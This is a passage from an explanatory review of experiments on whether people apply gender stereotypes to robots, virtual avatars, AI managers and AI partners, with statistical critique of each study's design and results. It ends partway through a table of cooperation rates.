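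But the students all saw both heads, so they could easily have noticed that only the hair and lips differed and guessed the experiment's purpose. The experiment also can't separate the effects of hair and lips. Hair probably mattered more, since Macrae and Martin had found that hair alone can activate gender stereotypes.

Later experiments reproduced parts of this result. Perugia and Lisy describe two by Bernotat and colleagues, who varied the shape of a drawn robot's body instead of its head. The male version had a waist 0.9 times as wide as its hips, and the female version had a waist half as wide as its hips and narrower shoulders. Each participant saw only one version. Participants in both the first experiment (83 people) and a repeat (107 people) found the female version more suitable for stereotypically female tasks. They rated it significantly more communal only in the repeat, and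 neither experiment showed a difference in agency. Participants also trusted the female version's abilities more, which the researchers had not predicted.

Experiments with the Furhat robot found the opposite, that the gender of its projected face affected agency but not communion. So there is support for both stereotypes, but they don't reliably appear together.

### What 35 papers found

Perugia and Lisy's review covers 35 papers from 2005 to 2021, with 3,902 participants in total. In each paper, researchers compared at least two gendered versions of the same humanoid robot.

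The researchers measured 132 outcomes in total. The robot's gender had a significant main effect, meaning an average difference across all participants, on 22 of them (17 percent). If gender had no effect on any of them, we would expect about 6.6 significant results by chance (132 × 0.05). A robot's gender therefore probably affects some judgements, but far fewer than researchers have tested.

The effects were clearest for communion, agency and suitability for gendered tasks. None of the 15 measures of liking, 8 measures of acceptance or 10 measures of competence showed a main effect. Participants may have thought a male robot was more dominant without thinking it would do a better job, even though people often associate men with being capable as well as assertive.

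But counting significant results is a crude way to combine experiments. It gives an outcome measured in 20 people the same weight as one measured in 421, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The review therefore shows that researchers rarely detected an effect on liking, but one may still exist.

The robot's gender also interacted with another factor, such as the robot's task or the participant's gender, on 32 outcomes. For 16 of these, the effect depended on whether the participant and the robot had the same gender. A match had a positive effect on eight outcomes and a mismatch on the other eight. Children tended to respond better to a robot of their own gender, but adults showed no consistent pattern.

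Newer experiments suggest that service work may be an exception. Perugia and Lisy found five further studies published between May 2021 and May 2022, three of them about service robots. In one, customers were more satisfied with a female robot than with a male one. People are used to seeing women in service jobs, so this preference may reflect a stereotype.

For many of the experiments that found no effect, we can't tell why. In 19 of the 35 papers, researchers statistically tested whether participants perceived the intended gender. In three others they asked about gender but did not test the answers, and in 13 they did not check. Even a successful check can be misleading. In one experiment, the "male" and "female" robots averaged 5.50 and 6.07 on what was apparently a seven-point scale. The difference was significant, but both averages were on the same side of the scale, so participants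 may have seen both robots as the same gender.

None of the papers reported any non-binary participants. About 1 percent of all participants chose "other" or did not disclose their gender, and some of them may have been non-binary. The review therefore has almost no evidence on how non-binary people judge gendered robots.

A robot's gender can also matter less than the gender people associate with its task. In *Keep an Eye on the Task!*, by Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues, 73 people followed instructions from a robot with a male or female name and voice. Some sorted items into a sewing box and others into a toolbox. Those with the sewing box made more errors and were less willing to accept the robot's help in future. The robot's gender had no main effect. The sewing items may have been harder to sort, so the errors are not clear evidence of a stereotype.

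In another experiment in the review, 120 people solved stereotypically male or female academic tasks with a robot. They were more willing to learn with it again when its gender did not match the task's stereotype. We would expect the opposite if people preferred robots in traditional gender roles.

### Robots meant to be neutral

If perceived gender causes stereotyping, people should stereotype a robot less when they see it as neutral. Bryant and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested a related idea in 2020 by showing 150 people videos of the Pepper robot with a male, female or neutral voice and name. Participants judged how competent the robot would be at different jobs and how much they would trust it to do them. The robot's gender made no significant difference to either judgement.

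Participants' views of the robot's competence predicted their trust in it better than the robot's gender or the participants' own gender did. This is unsurprising, since people are unlikely to trust a robot with surgery if they think it would do it badly. With about 50 people per group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations between two groups, so it could have missed a smaller difference.

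A larger problem is that most participants who heard Pepper's ambiguous voice took the robot for male. The lack of a difference between the neutral and male robots is therefore weak evidence of how people treat a robot they see as neutral.

Several other experiments in Perugia and Lisy's review also did not confirm that people saw the neutral version as neutral. Jung and colleagues compared a robot in a man's hat, one in pink earmuffs and one with no gender cues. Participants found the one with no cues more male than the one in the hat. In an experiment by Paetzel and colleagues, a neutral face did not look significantly different in gender from a male one. Two more research teams included a neutral robot but did not check how people perceived it.

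Guidi, Boor and colleagues (2022) found in *Ambivalent stereotypes towards gendered robots* that people could stereotype neutral robots too. They distinguish two kinds of mixed stereotype: paternalistic ones, which rate someone higher on communion than on agency, and envious ones, which do the reverse. People applied the paternalistic stereotype to female robots but not to male ones, and the pattern was stronger among men than women.

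Men rated gender-neutral robots higher on communion than on agency, as they did female robots, while women rated the neutral robots higher on agency than on communion. Guidi and colleagues conclude that gender neutrality is not enough to protect a robot from bias.

A small robot with large eyes may score higher on communion than on agency because it looks friendly rather than because people see it as female. But if men and women rated the same neutral robots, appearance alone can't explain why their ratings went in opposite directions. Men may have been more likely to see those robots as female and women more likely to see them as male.

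In *Models of (Often) Ambivalent Robot Stereotypes*, the same six researchers (Perugia, Boor and colleagues) had 120 people rate 80 robots on communion, agency and suitability for male and female tasks. With 80 robots, the results depend less on one unusual design than those of the experiment with two heads. However, the robots vary in size, shape and apparent purpose as well as gender, so it is harder to tell which feature caused a stereotype.

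### Nine faces and 359 people

Reina and colleagues ran the most direct test of neutral faces and deliberately recruited non-binary participants. Their final sample had 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Participants believed they were giving feedback on a prototype virtual assistant.

Participants saw all nine hairless faces from Parlangeli and colleagues' validated set, in random order. For each face, they answered five questions about agency, such as whether the avatar could behave as a leader, and five about communion, such as whether it could show compassion. They also rated how likeable and attractive the avatar was and how willing they were to interact with it.

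The results supported none of the researchers' predictions. The researchers had expected participants to see feminine faces as less agentic and more communal than masculine ones, and to apply neither stereotype to neutral faces. They had also expected non-binary participants to prefer the neutral faces.

The avatar's gender had no significant effect on any rating. The F statistic, which is around 1 when groups differ no more than chance would produce, ranged from 1.00 for agency to 2.40 for attractiveness (p = .421 for all five ratings after correction). By contrast, F for the participant's gender ranged from 27.96 to 58.00. This was because non-binary participants gave lower ratings than men and women on every measure:

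| Rating | Scale | Men | Women | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 1–7 | 4.52 | 4.41 | 3.26 |
| Communion | 1–7 | 4.36 | 4.16 | 3.15 |
| Willingness to interact | 1–7 | 4.52 | 4.20 | 2.77 |
| Likeability | 1–5 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Attractiveness | 0–100 | 52.8 | 49.7 | 28.1 |

Men and women did not differ significantly. The gap between them and non-binary participants was similar for masculine, feminine and neutral faces, so non-binary participants were not reacting only to clearly gendered avatars.

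### How attitudes explain the gap

After rating the faces, participants completed questionnaires about hostile and benevolent sexism towards women and similar attitudes towards men. Benevolence towards men includes the belief that women should support and care for them. Non-binary participants scored lower than the other groups on all four scales. On hostility towards men, non-binary participants averaged 0.67, women 2.44 and men 2.84.

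When Reina and colleagues added these attitudes to the analysis, the participant's gender no longer had a significant effect on agency, communion or likeability. For agency, F fell from 42.99 to 1.31. The effect remained significant for attractiveness and willingness to interact (p = .025 for both).

Hostility towards men was the only attitude that significantly predicted all five ratings across the whole sample. Each extra point on that scale went with an increase of 0.27 in agency, 0.25 in communion, 0.30 in willingness to interact, 0.13 in likeability and 6.57 in attractiveness. We can use the first coefficient to estimate how much of the gap in agency ratings between men and non-binary people this attitude accounts for:

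(2.84 − 0.67) × 0.27 ≈ 0.59

Hostility towards men accounts for a little under half of the 1.26-point gap (4.52 − 3.26). This is only a rough estimate, because the model also includes the other attitudes and their interactions.

People who are more hostile to men also like avatars more, including feminine ones, which seems odd. Reina and colleagues suggest that some people may tend to give high answers. Someone who agrees strongly with statements about men may also rate faces generously, whatever their gender.

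A general habit of giving high answers cannot fully explain this, because it should have raised the ratings among men, women and non-binary people alike. Greater benevolence towards men went with higher ratings of the avatars among men, but with lower ratings among women and non-binary people. Reina and colleagues propose that men may have seen all the faces as more masculine than the other participants did, which would fit the male default found with robots. But they did not ask participants what gender they saw, so the experiment can't test this explanation.

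Some results suggested that the effect of people's attitudes depended on the avatar's gender. Each extra point of hostility towards men was associated with an increase in attractiveness ratings of 9.63 for masculine faces, 5.89 for neutral ones and 4.20 for feminine ones. The relationship between hostile sexism and ratings of agency and communion also depended on the gender of both the face and the participant. These last results only just reached significance (p = .048). The researchers tested 20 effects on each of five ratings. They corrected for the number of ratings but not the number of effects, so one or two weak results could easily be due to chance.

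The attitude scores also don't establish why non-binary people gave lower ratings. Men's and non-binary people's scores were so far apart that the model had few people with similar attitudes to compare across the two groups. A group difference can then stop being significant partly because the estimate becomes less precise.

Non-binary participants may have given lower ratings because they rejected the gender stereotypes that the questions suggested, or because they disliked faces that varied only from masculine to feminine and had no hair, clothes or other ways to express gender. Their ratings were already lower for the first face they saw, so seeing the whole series can't be the only reason. A general dislike of AI assistants, which the questionnaire did not measure, could also have produced the gap.

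### Why the experiments disagree

Hair is the most likely reason why Eyssel and Hegel found stereotypes and Reina and colleagues did not. People who saw faces without hair may have been able to sort them by gender without thinking about gender while rating them, as in Martin and Macrae's priming experiments. Reina and colleagues also suspect that their gender cues were too subtle.

Other results fit this explanation. People stereotyped the bodies that Bernotat and colleagues drew, which had exaggerated proportions. In an experiment by Rea and colleagues, the only difference was whether people called a robot named Taylor "he" or "she". The 39 participants noticed the gender but did not apply stereotypes. A better test would show the same faces with and without gendered hair and measure perceived gender and stereotypes each time.

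Strong cues could also bring a stereotype to mind without making people see the robot as a woman or a man. A pink ribbon might remind someone of traditional femininity even if they see the robot only as a machine. Perugia and Lisy raise the possibility that experimenters find stereotypes partly because they gender robots in such stereotypical ways.

The number of faces used may matter as much as their hair. Reina and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual faces as well as between people. This is a good way to avoid mistaking the effect of one friendly-looking face for an effect of gender, but three faces of each kind provide little data for estimating differences between faces.

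Suppose the average communion ratings of faces of the same gender have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of three faces is then uncertain by 0.5/√3 ≈ 0.29, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.41. With so few faces, a difference must be about 2.45 times this uncertainty to be significant, or about one point on the seven-point scale. Recruiting more participants would barely lower this threshold. In this illustrative case, even a sample of 359 people could miss a moderate effect of avatar gender.

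Eyssel and Hegel, by contrast, used only two robot heads, so they could estimate precisely how people judged those heads but not whether other long- and short-haired robots would produce the same result. The two experiments may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since theirs found a difference between two particular pictures and the other failed to find a general difference across nine.

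Whether participants saw every version or only one does not explain the disagreement, because they saw every version in both experiments. Bernotat and colleagues showed each person only one robot and still found some stereotyping. But comparing versions can make an effect larger, as it seems to have done when Pinelli and colleagues asked which gender suited a chatbot.

Participants who guess the purpose of an experiment may also change their answers. Some may give the stereotypical answers they think the researchers want, while others may avoid them to show that they aren't sexist. The first reaction could have affected Eyssel and Hegel's results, and the second could have affected Reina and colleagues' results. Deliberate answers would be less of a problem if studies measured how people behave towards an avatar, or how quickly they respond to words after seeing it.

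The experiments show no clear trend in stereotyping over time, although changing attitudes since 2012 might have reduced it. In 2011, Nomura and Takagi found that a robot's gendered name had no effect on four traits. A decade later, Bernotat and colleagues reported stereotypes based on body shape, and Grassini and Guidi found them again in 2026. The cues differ so much between these experiments that we can learn little about changes in society by comparing their dates.

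People may also rely less on stereotypes when they know more about a machine. Perugia and Lisy note that most of the effects on stereotyping came from experiments with pictures, which give people little to judge except appearance. *Appearance* (McDonnell and Mutlu, 2021) cites an analysis of 65 studies comparing virtual and physical agents. Of these studies, 78.5 percent found that physical agents improved people's perceptions or performance. Results from pictures of robots may therefore not apply to robots that people meet.

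A real task does not necessarily remove stereotypes, however. In *The Interplay of Gender and Anthropomorphism in AI Avatar Design* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 14 people in Hong Kong completed financial tasks with either male or female avatars. The avatar's gender had no significant effect on trust or emotional engagement, but with seven people per group, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. In interviews, most participants said the avatar's gender made little difference to them, but a few associated male avatars with authority on investments and found female avatars more approachable for customer service.

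## How AI managers are judged with and without a face

Stereotypes about authority should matter most when a machine has some authority over people. Researchers in Dublin ran three experiments in which an AI manager chose one member of a small team for a bonus. In two of them, participants learned the manager's gender mainly from words, and in the third they saw its face. The results conflict on whether the manager's gender matters and on which gender people judge more harshly.

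### Why leadership is a hard case

People tend to expect women to be communal and leaders to be agentic. According to Eagly and Karau's role congruity theory (2002), this mismatch leads to prejudice against female leaders. People may consider a woman less suitable to lead than an equally good man, and they may dislike her if she behaves assertively, as they expect a leader to.

Heilman and Caleo's lack-of-fit framework describes how the same mismatch affects judgements of ability. An evaluator who thinks a job requires masculine traits expects a woman to do it less well, and interprets ambiguous information about her work unfavourably. The framework predicts that clear evidence of competence will reduce this bias, because the evaluator has less to guess.

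*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) bases its predictions about AI managers on both theories. It also cites a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies and found that men and women were equally effective leaders overall. Evaluators still rated men more favourably in male-dominated fields and women more favourably in fields such as education and social services.

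People may rate a real man and a real woman differently as managers because the two actually managed differently. Researchers can avoid this problem with an AI manager because they control every decision it appears to make.

### One award and six kinds of manager

In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) recruited 556 American adults, about half of them women, to solve a puzzle in teams of three. Participants first rated human, AI, male and female managers in general. They scored from 0 to 10 how trustworthy, competent and fair such managers were when giving awards, and how willing they would be to work for one.

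Each participant then had two minutes to pick out a robber from five cartoon suspects. Afterwards, participants learned that a manager would give the best player on their team an extra £0.50. The researchers described the manager as either an experienced human or a trained AI, and as male, female or of no specified gender. The team discussed the same puzzle in a text chat, and everyone rated their own and their teammates' contributions. After a 20-second wait, they learned who had won and rated the manager on the same four qualities. There was no real manager, and the winner was random, so no kind of manager made better decisions than another.

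Before the task, participants had no strong preference for human or AI managers, or for male or female ones. Afterwards, winners rated their managers more highly than losers did. Cui and Yasseri conclude that male managers benefited more from giving an award, and that people judged female managers, especially female AI managers, more harshly for withholding one. Trinity College Dublin's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) similarly reports that participants reacted more negatively to a female AI manager than to a male one that made the same decision.

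The published regression compares each group with people who won an award from a male human manager, so it does not make that comparison directly. The table below gives the differences in fairness ratings among women, adjusted for their age, education, earlier ratings and view of their own contribution. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the comparison group.

| Manager | Women who won | Women who did not win |
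|---|---|---|
| Male human | 0 (comparison group) | −1.64 |
| Female human | −1.65 | −2.21* |
| Unspecified human | −0.23 | −2.34* |
| Male AI | +0.60 | −1.33 |
| Female AI | −1.13 | −3.47* |
| Unspecified AI | −0.41 | −3.60* |

Among women who did not win, the female AI manager scored 2.14 points lower on fairness than the male AI manager. This is the female AI's figure minus the male AI's. The subtraction is needed to isolate the manager's gender because a woman who lost under a female AI differs from the comparison group in three ways: she did not win, her manager was an AI, and it was female.

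We can also estimate whether chance could explain this gap. The model covers 246 women. A third of them should have won, which leaves about 27 losers for each of the six kinds of manager. The residual standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings typically fall from the model's predictions, was 2.82. The standard error of the difference is then roughly

2.82 × √(1/27 + 1/27) ≈ 0.77

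The gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, it is one of many comparisons between managers that could have produced a striking result. The model also treats teammates as independent, although they had the same manager and had just talked to each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The gap may have little to do with being denied the award. Among women who won, the female AI scored 1.73 points lower than the male AI. That gap is almost as large as the one among women who missed out, but much less certain because there were half as many winners as losers. Missing out lowered fairness ratings by 2.34 points for the female AI and 1.93 for the male AI. The ratings fit a general preference for the male AI at least as well as a special penalty for a female AI that withholds an award.

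The bias is also less clear for human managers. Among women who did not win, the female human manager scored only 0.57 points lower than the male one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among winners, the gap was 1.65 points, which was also not significant (p = .14). Men who won rated male and female human managers almost equally on fairness, with a gap of 0.10.

Women who did not win judged the AI of unspecified gender as harshly as the female AI. If people assume that an AI without a stated gender is male, these women should have judged it more like the male AI. Perhaps the male label made the manager seem fairer, rather than the female label making it seem less fair, or perhaps the small group with a male AI happened to contain more lenient people. The survey did not measure what gender participants imagined, because its only question about the manager's gender was a memory check,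 and "gender unspecified" was the correct answer for this group.

Men who did not win rated the unspecified AI 2.00 points below their comparison group, slightly better than the female AI at 2.87 points below. With groups of this size, a gap of 0.87 could easily be due to chance.

Among women who did not win the award, those who rated their own contribution further above their teammates' gave lower fairness ratings. Each point of difference lowered the rating by 0.75 points under a human manager and 0.44 under an AI. This fits Cui and Yasseri's prediction that people who think they deserved an award would resent a human manager's decision more than an AI's.

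### A written description of the manager

Han and colleagues ran two experiments with the same puzzle and award, using only AI managers, to test whether evidence of competence protects a female AI manager. In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a one-sentence description of the manager before they learned who had won. The description said either that the manager had strong problem-solving abilities and took initiative (highly competent) or that the manager sometimes struggled with complex problems and preferred guidance (less competent). It referred to the manager as "she", "he" or "the manager", and participants saw no picture.

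Afterwards, participants rated how trustworthy, competent and fair the manager was, how suitable it was as a leader and as a teammate, and how willing they were to work with it. The researchers expected people to judge female managers more harshly, especially after bad news, and expected the competent description to reduce this bias.

The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings, alone or in combination with competence or the award, so the description had no measurable gender bias to reduce. Winning the award had the largest effect, with partial eta squared between .046 and .075. The description had much smaller effects, from .006 to .014, on ratings of competence, leadership, suitability as a teammate and willingness to work with the manager. It had no significant overall effect on ratings of fairness or trust.

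Han and colleagues conclude that competence matters most when an AI delivers bad news. The description affected all six ratings among losers but only the leadership rating among winners. However, the experiment had about 780 losers and only 380 winners, so an effect of the same size would have been easier to detect among losers. The interaction between description and award, which tests the difference directly, was not significant for any rating. The fairness ratings did show a pattern in the predicted direction, with F = 8.39 for the description among losers and 0.03 among winners.

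The lack of a gender effect is consistent with Rea and colleagues' small experiment, in which calling a robot "he" or "she" did not lead to stereotyping.

### Making faces by reverse correlation

In the second experiment, a face replaced the description. An artist's drawing of a competent woman would reflect that artist's idea of one, so the researchers used reverse correlation, a method for building a picture of what many people imagine. It has three steps:

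1. The researchers take a base face and add random visual noise to it, which produces many slightly different versions.
2. People see two noisy versions at a time and choose the one that better fits a target, such as a highly competent woman.
3. The researchers average the images that people chose for that target.

Each chosen image is the base face plus some noise, so the average of n images is

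base face + (noise₁ + noise₂ + … + noiseₙ) / n

If people chose images at random, the noise would mostly cancel out, and the average would look like the base face. Averaging n images shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so in an average of 100 images it is about a tenth as strong as in one image. But if people tend to choose images in which the noise darkens the lips, the lips will be darker in the average too. Researchers can therefore use the method to capture features that people associate with competent women without asking them to name any.

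These choices, made by 152 people, produced four composite faces, one male and one female at each of two levels of competence, high and low. The researchers then averaged the male and female composites to make an ambiguous face for each level.

The ambiguous faces are midpoints between people's ideas of a man and a woman, and nobody chose them because they looked ambiguous. So they may not look like an androgynous person, as with Greenberg's blends.

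Another 226 people rated the six composites, with these average results:

| Face | Femininity | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, high competence | 7.08 | 6.61 | 6.16 |
| Female, low competence | 7.50 | 5.74 | 6.39 |
| Ambiguous, high competence | 5.03 | 6.09 | 5.84 |
| Ambiguous, low competence | 6.11 | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| Male, high competence | 2.69 | 6.18 | 5.75 |
| Male, low competence | 5.16 | 4.28 | 4.73 |

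As intended, the female faces looked more feminine than the male ones, and the high-competence faces looked more competent than the low-competence ones. But the method did not keep gender and competence separate. The low-competence male face looked about as feminine as the high-competence ambiguous face, and not significantly less feminine than the low-competence ambiguous one (p = .097).

The low-competence faces were also blurrier, so participants who saw a high-competence manager saw a sharper picture. Han and colleagues suggest that people agree less about what an incompetent person looks like, so their choices produce a less coherent average.

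### A small advantage for feminine-looking managers

In the second experiment, 1,348 participants each saw one of these faces without a description. At the end, with the face still on the screen, they rated how feminine and how masculine the manager looked, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings varied widely. Some found the male face fairly feminine, some found the female face fairly masculine, and people saw the ambiguous face as male, female, or equally masculine and feminine.

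Because of this disagreement, the researchers grouped participants by the gender they perceived rather than by the face they had seen. The manager counted as feminine if a participant rated it more feminine than masculine, as masculine if the reverse was true, and as ambiguous if the two ratings were equal.

Participants who saw the manager as feminine rated it as more competent (p = .002, partial eta squared = .009) and more trustworthy (p = .016, partial eta squared = .006) than those who saw it as masculine. Managers in the ambiguous group scored in between and did not differ significantly from either. Perceived gender had no significant overall effect on the other four ratings. If we multiply each p-value by six to correct for testing six ratings, the effect on competence remains significant (p = .012), but the effect on trust does not (p = .096).

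Winning a random 50 pence award affected people's opinion of the manager far more than its perceived gender did. The award had a partial eta squared of .059 for competence and .072 for trust.

The masculine-looking managers were judged less favorably, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Role congruity theory is mainly about suitability for leadership, and the manager's gender had no significant overall effect on ratings of suitability in either experiment.

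Han and colleagues say that feminine-looking managers had an advantage mainly among participants who won the award, and only when the manager had a high-competence face. The evidence for both conditions is weak. Among losers, the effect of perceived gender on competence ratings only just missed significance (p = .056), and no test showed that the effect depended on the award. The effect did not seem to depend on the face's competence either. In winners' competence ratings, the interaction between perceived gender and face competence had a p-value of .998, so the gender gap was almost identical for high- and low-competence faces.

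The claim about high-competence faces comes from comparing pairs of groups. Six ratings, three pairs of perceived genders, two levels of competence and two outcomes give 72 possible comparisons. Eight were significant. If perceived gender made no difference, we would expect three or four significant results without correcting for the number of tests. All eight favoured feminine-looking managers, but ratings from the same people tend to rise and fall together, so the eight results are not independent.

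### What perceived gender can explain

The researchers treated masculinity and femininity as opposite ends of one scale based on a principal component analysis, which finds the combination of ratings that captures the most variation. The first component accounted for 76 percent of the variance, and the two ratings had loadings (weights in the combination) of 0.71 and −0.71. They took the equal size of these loadings as evidence that both ratings contributed equally to perceived gender.

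But with two standardised ratings, the loadings are always this size. If the correlation between the ratings is r, the loadings are plus or minus 1/√2, or about 0.71, for any r other than zero. Only the share of variance depends on how closely the ratings are related, and it equals

(1 + |r|) / 2

The share would be 50 percent if masculinity and femininity were unrelated and 100 percent if they were exact opposites. A share of 76 percent gives |r| = 2 × 0.76 − 1 = 0.52. The loadings have opposite signs, so the correlation is negative. Its square is 0.27, so each rating accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. People who found a face more feminine tended to find it less masculine, but many answers did not follow this pattern.

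The grouping rule puts someone who rates a face 6 for femininity and 5 for masculinity in the same group as someone who answers 10 and 0. The ambiguous group combines people who answered 8 and 8 with people who answered 0 and 0. A designer can therefore learn little from its middling scores about how people would judge a manager they actually found ambiguous.

A more serious problem, as in the bank chatbot experiment, is that the researchers randomly assigned the faces but not the gender people perceived in them.

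The timing makes this worse because participants rated the manager's femininity after learning whether they had won the award, and just before rating its competence and trustworthiness. A delighted winner might see the face as kinder and therefore more feminine, and also rate the manager as more trustworthy. The analysis adjusts for the average effect of winning, but not for differences in how pleased the winners were.

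Comparing participants by the face they saw would preserve the benefits of random assignment, but a difference between the male and female faces still might not come from gender. Before the puzzle, the separate group of raters had scored the female composites higher on average than the male ones for both competence (6.18 to 5.23) and warmth (6.28 to 5.24), and people who seem warm tend to seem trustworthy.

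The final survey showed the manager's face and asked participants how competent the manager "appears", so they may have rated the face, as the earlier raters did, rather than the manager's decision. The two sets of ratings don't fully match, however. The earlier raters saw a much larger competence gap between the low-competence faces than between the high-competence ones, while winners' ratings in the main experiment showed about the same gap for both.

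Gender stereotypes may still have played a part, since the faces came from people's mental images of men and women. If people imagine an incompetent man as colder than an incompetent woman, the composites will look that way. The stereotype may then have had its effect when the faces were created rather than when participants judged the manager.

### Do faces create a bias that text does not?

Han and colleagues conclude from these two experiments that a face triggers gendered judgements that text does not. The bank chatbot experiment was one reason to expect this, but it compared an ambiguous face with an icon, not with written text. Fadaei and colleagues also later found that people perceive gender in a chatbot's writing.

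The main argument is that perceived gender had a significant effect with faces, while the manager's stated gender had none in text. That does not establish that the two effects differ. Suppose one experiment finds a gender gap of 0.50 points and another finds a gap of 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.20. Only the first gap is significant. But the difference between them is 0.25, and its standard error is

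√(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.28

so the two experiments are quite compatible. To support their conclusion, the researchers would need to combine the data and test whether the effect of gender depended on the format. They do not report such a test.

The published results suggest the difference may be modest. Among winners, the partial eta squared for gender's effect on competence was .010 in text and .020 with faces. Chance alone would produce about .005 in groups of this size. Among losers, it was .001 in text and .006 with faces.

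The text experiment could also have missed effects as small as those found with faces. The researchers say it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of f = .121, equivalent to a partial eta squared of about .014. That figure fits a comparison of all 12 groups at once, but comparing only the three gender conditions is more sensitive. By a standard calculation, the experiment had about an 84 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on competence, but only about a two-in-three chance for the one on trust. The true chances may be lower, since researchers tend to overestimate small effects that only just reach significance.

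Even if the results differ, the face may not be the reason. These were separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to text or faces. In the text experiment, "gender" meant the pronoun the researchers had assigned, while in the face experiment it meant the gender participants perceived. The unspecified manager had no gender cues in text, but a blend of male and female cues as a face. Participants in the text experiment also rated how competent the manager's evaluation was in making the award, which is different from rating how competent a face appears.

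The descriptions in the text experiment may also have reduced gender bias. Every participant read explicit information about the manager's ability, and the lack-of-fit framework predicts that clear information of this kind reduces bias. The face experiment gave no such information. A text experiment that mentioned the manager's gender but not its ability might have found a bias.

### Why gender labels mattered in the first experiment

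One possible reason gender made a difference in Cui and Yasseri's experiment is that participants heard nothing about their manager's ability. The gender cues were also much stronger than a couple of pronouns. Participants read in the instructions that they would learn their manager's type or gender, and the screen displayed both the type and the gender when the team got its manager and again while it waited for the decision. A representative image accompanied the label, so the experiment did not test the effect of words alone.

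Participants also read that the researchers had trained each AI on data from groups of a single gender, for example only women, and had then given the AI that gender. This made gender seem relevant to how the manager would decide. Someone might distrust a "female" AI because it had learned only from women's teams, without imagining the AI itself as a woman. The same worry should apply to an AI trained only on men, though, so the training description does not explain why participants preferred the male AI.

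Cui and Yasseri fitted separate models for men and women, while Han and colleagues analysed everyone together. If only women preferred the male AI, combining them with men would roughly halve the average gap.

But a gap of the size found among women in the first experiment would have been hard to miss in the text experiment, even if it were halved. The text experiment had about 260 losers for each gender condition. If ratings varied as much as before, the standard error of a difference between two conditions would be

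2.82 × √(1/260 + 1/260) ≈ 0.25

Half of 2.14 is 1.07, which is more than four times this standard error. Either the weaker cues and the competence descriptions removed most of the bias, or the first experiment, with about 27 women in each group, overestimated it.

An experiment with a different task suggests that gender labels can affect how people treat AI. In Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), 402 participants exploited AI partners labelled female and distrusted those labelled male about as much as they did human partners with the same labels.

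## How people pay, trust and cooperate with gendered AI agents

Participants in Cui and Yasseri's experiment lost nothing by calling an AI manager unfair. In other experiments, people had something to lose, such as part of their own money or a bonus that depended on trusting an AI partner. They gave less money to a female assistant than to a male one, but they cooperated more with partners labelled female.

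### Sharing money with an assistant

Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, describes a University of Limerick experiment in which 189 people did work tasks with an AI assistant in a virtual-reality office. The assistant appeared as a chatbot, a faceless, motionless desk robot, or a human-looking avatar sitting beside the participant. According to Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins*, 93 people worked with a male avatar, Johan, and 96 with a female one, Johanna, both running on the same language model. Participants then divided 4 Swiss francs between themselves and their assistant, and on average gave Johanna 42 centimes less than Johan.

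Headlines such as Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) suggest that Johanna's pay was 10 percent below Johan's, but the numbers don't fit that reading. Landymore gives the gap as 10.25 percent. If 42 centimes were 10.25 percent of Johan's pay, Johan would have received

0.42 / 0.1025 ≈ 4.10 francs

which is more than the whole pot. The percentage is almost certainly a share of the pot, since 42 centimes is 10.5 percent of 4 francs. The relative gap was therefore larger than 10 percent. If people gave Johan half the pot, for example, Johan got 2 francs and Johanna got 1.58, or 21 percent less.

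How precise this estimate is depends on how much people's splits varied. With a standard deviation of 1 franc, the standard error of the gap would be

1 × √(1/93 + 1/96) ≈ 0.15 francs

and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 71 centimes. The gap would stop being significant if the standard deviation were above roughly 1.5 francs.

Participants also trusted Johan more, according to Euronews, and found Johanna less human-like. Seeming less human-like could explain why Johanna was paid less, because people gave the human-looking avatars more money and more credit for the work than they gave the chatbot or the robot. However, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites earlier research in which people saw female bots as more human-like than male ones. Johanna's lower rating may therefore come from this particular avatar rather than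 from its gender, the same problem as with Eyssel and Hegel's two robot heads.

The experiment had no human-looking avatar of ambiguous or unspecified gender. The chatbot and the robot had no face to suggest a gender, but they also lacked a human body, so they can't serve as a neutral version of Johan and Johanna. We therefore don't know whether people paid Johanna less, or Johan more, than they would have paid an ambiguous avatar.

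In interviews, participants denied that the assistants' human-likeness had influenced them. Participants in a 1997 study by Nass and colleagues similarly denied that a computer's voice had made any difference. Novelty may also have raised the avatars' pay. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes research in which people who met avatars with the same two names in a virtual workspace reacted with surprise, amazement and curiosity.

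### Cooperating with a labelled partner

Bazazi and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test cooperation. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"). If both cooperate, they get 70 points each, and if both defect, they get 30 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets the lowest possible score. A player therefore always scores higher by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

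In July 2023, 402 people in the UK (223 women and 179 men) played ten rounds online, each with a different partner. They earned an average bonus of £3.91 from their points. The first two partners were a human and an AI bot with no gender label. The other eight covered every combination of human or AI with four labels: male, female, non-binary/fluid, and "does not identify with a gender". A computer actually picked every partner's move at random, so how cooperative partners were did not depend on their label.

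| Partner | Female | Male | Non-binary | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.2% | 39.1% | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| AI | 55.0% | 40.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |

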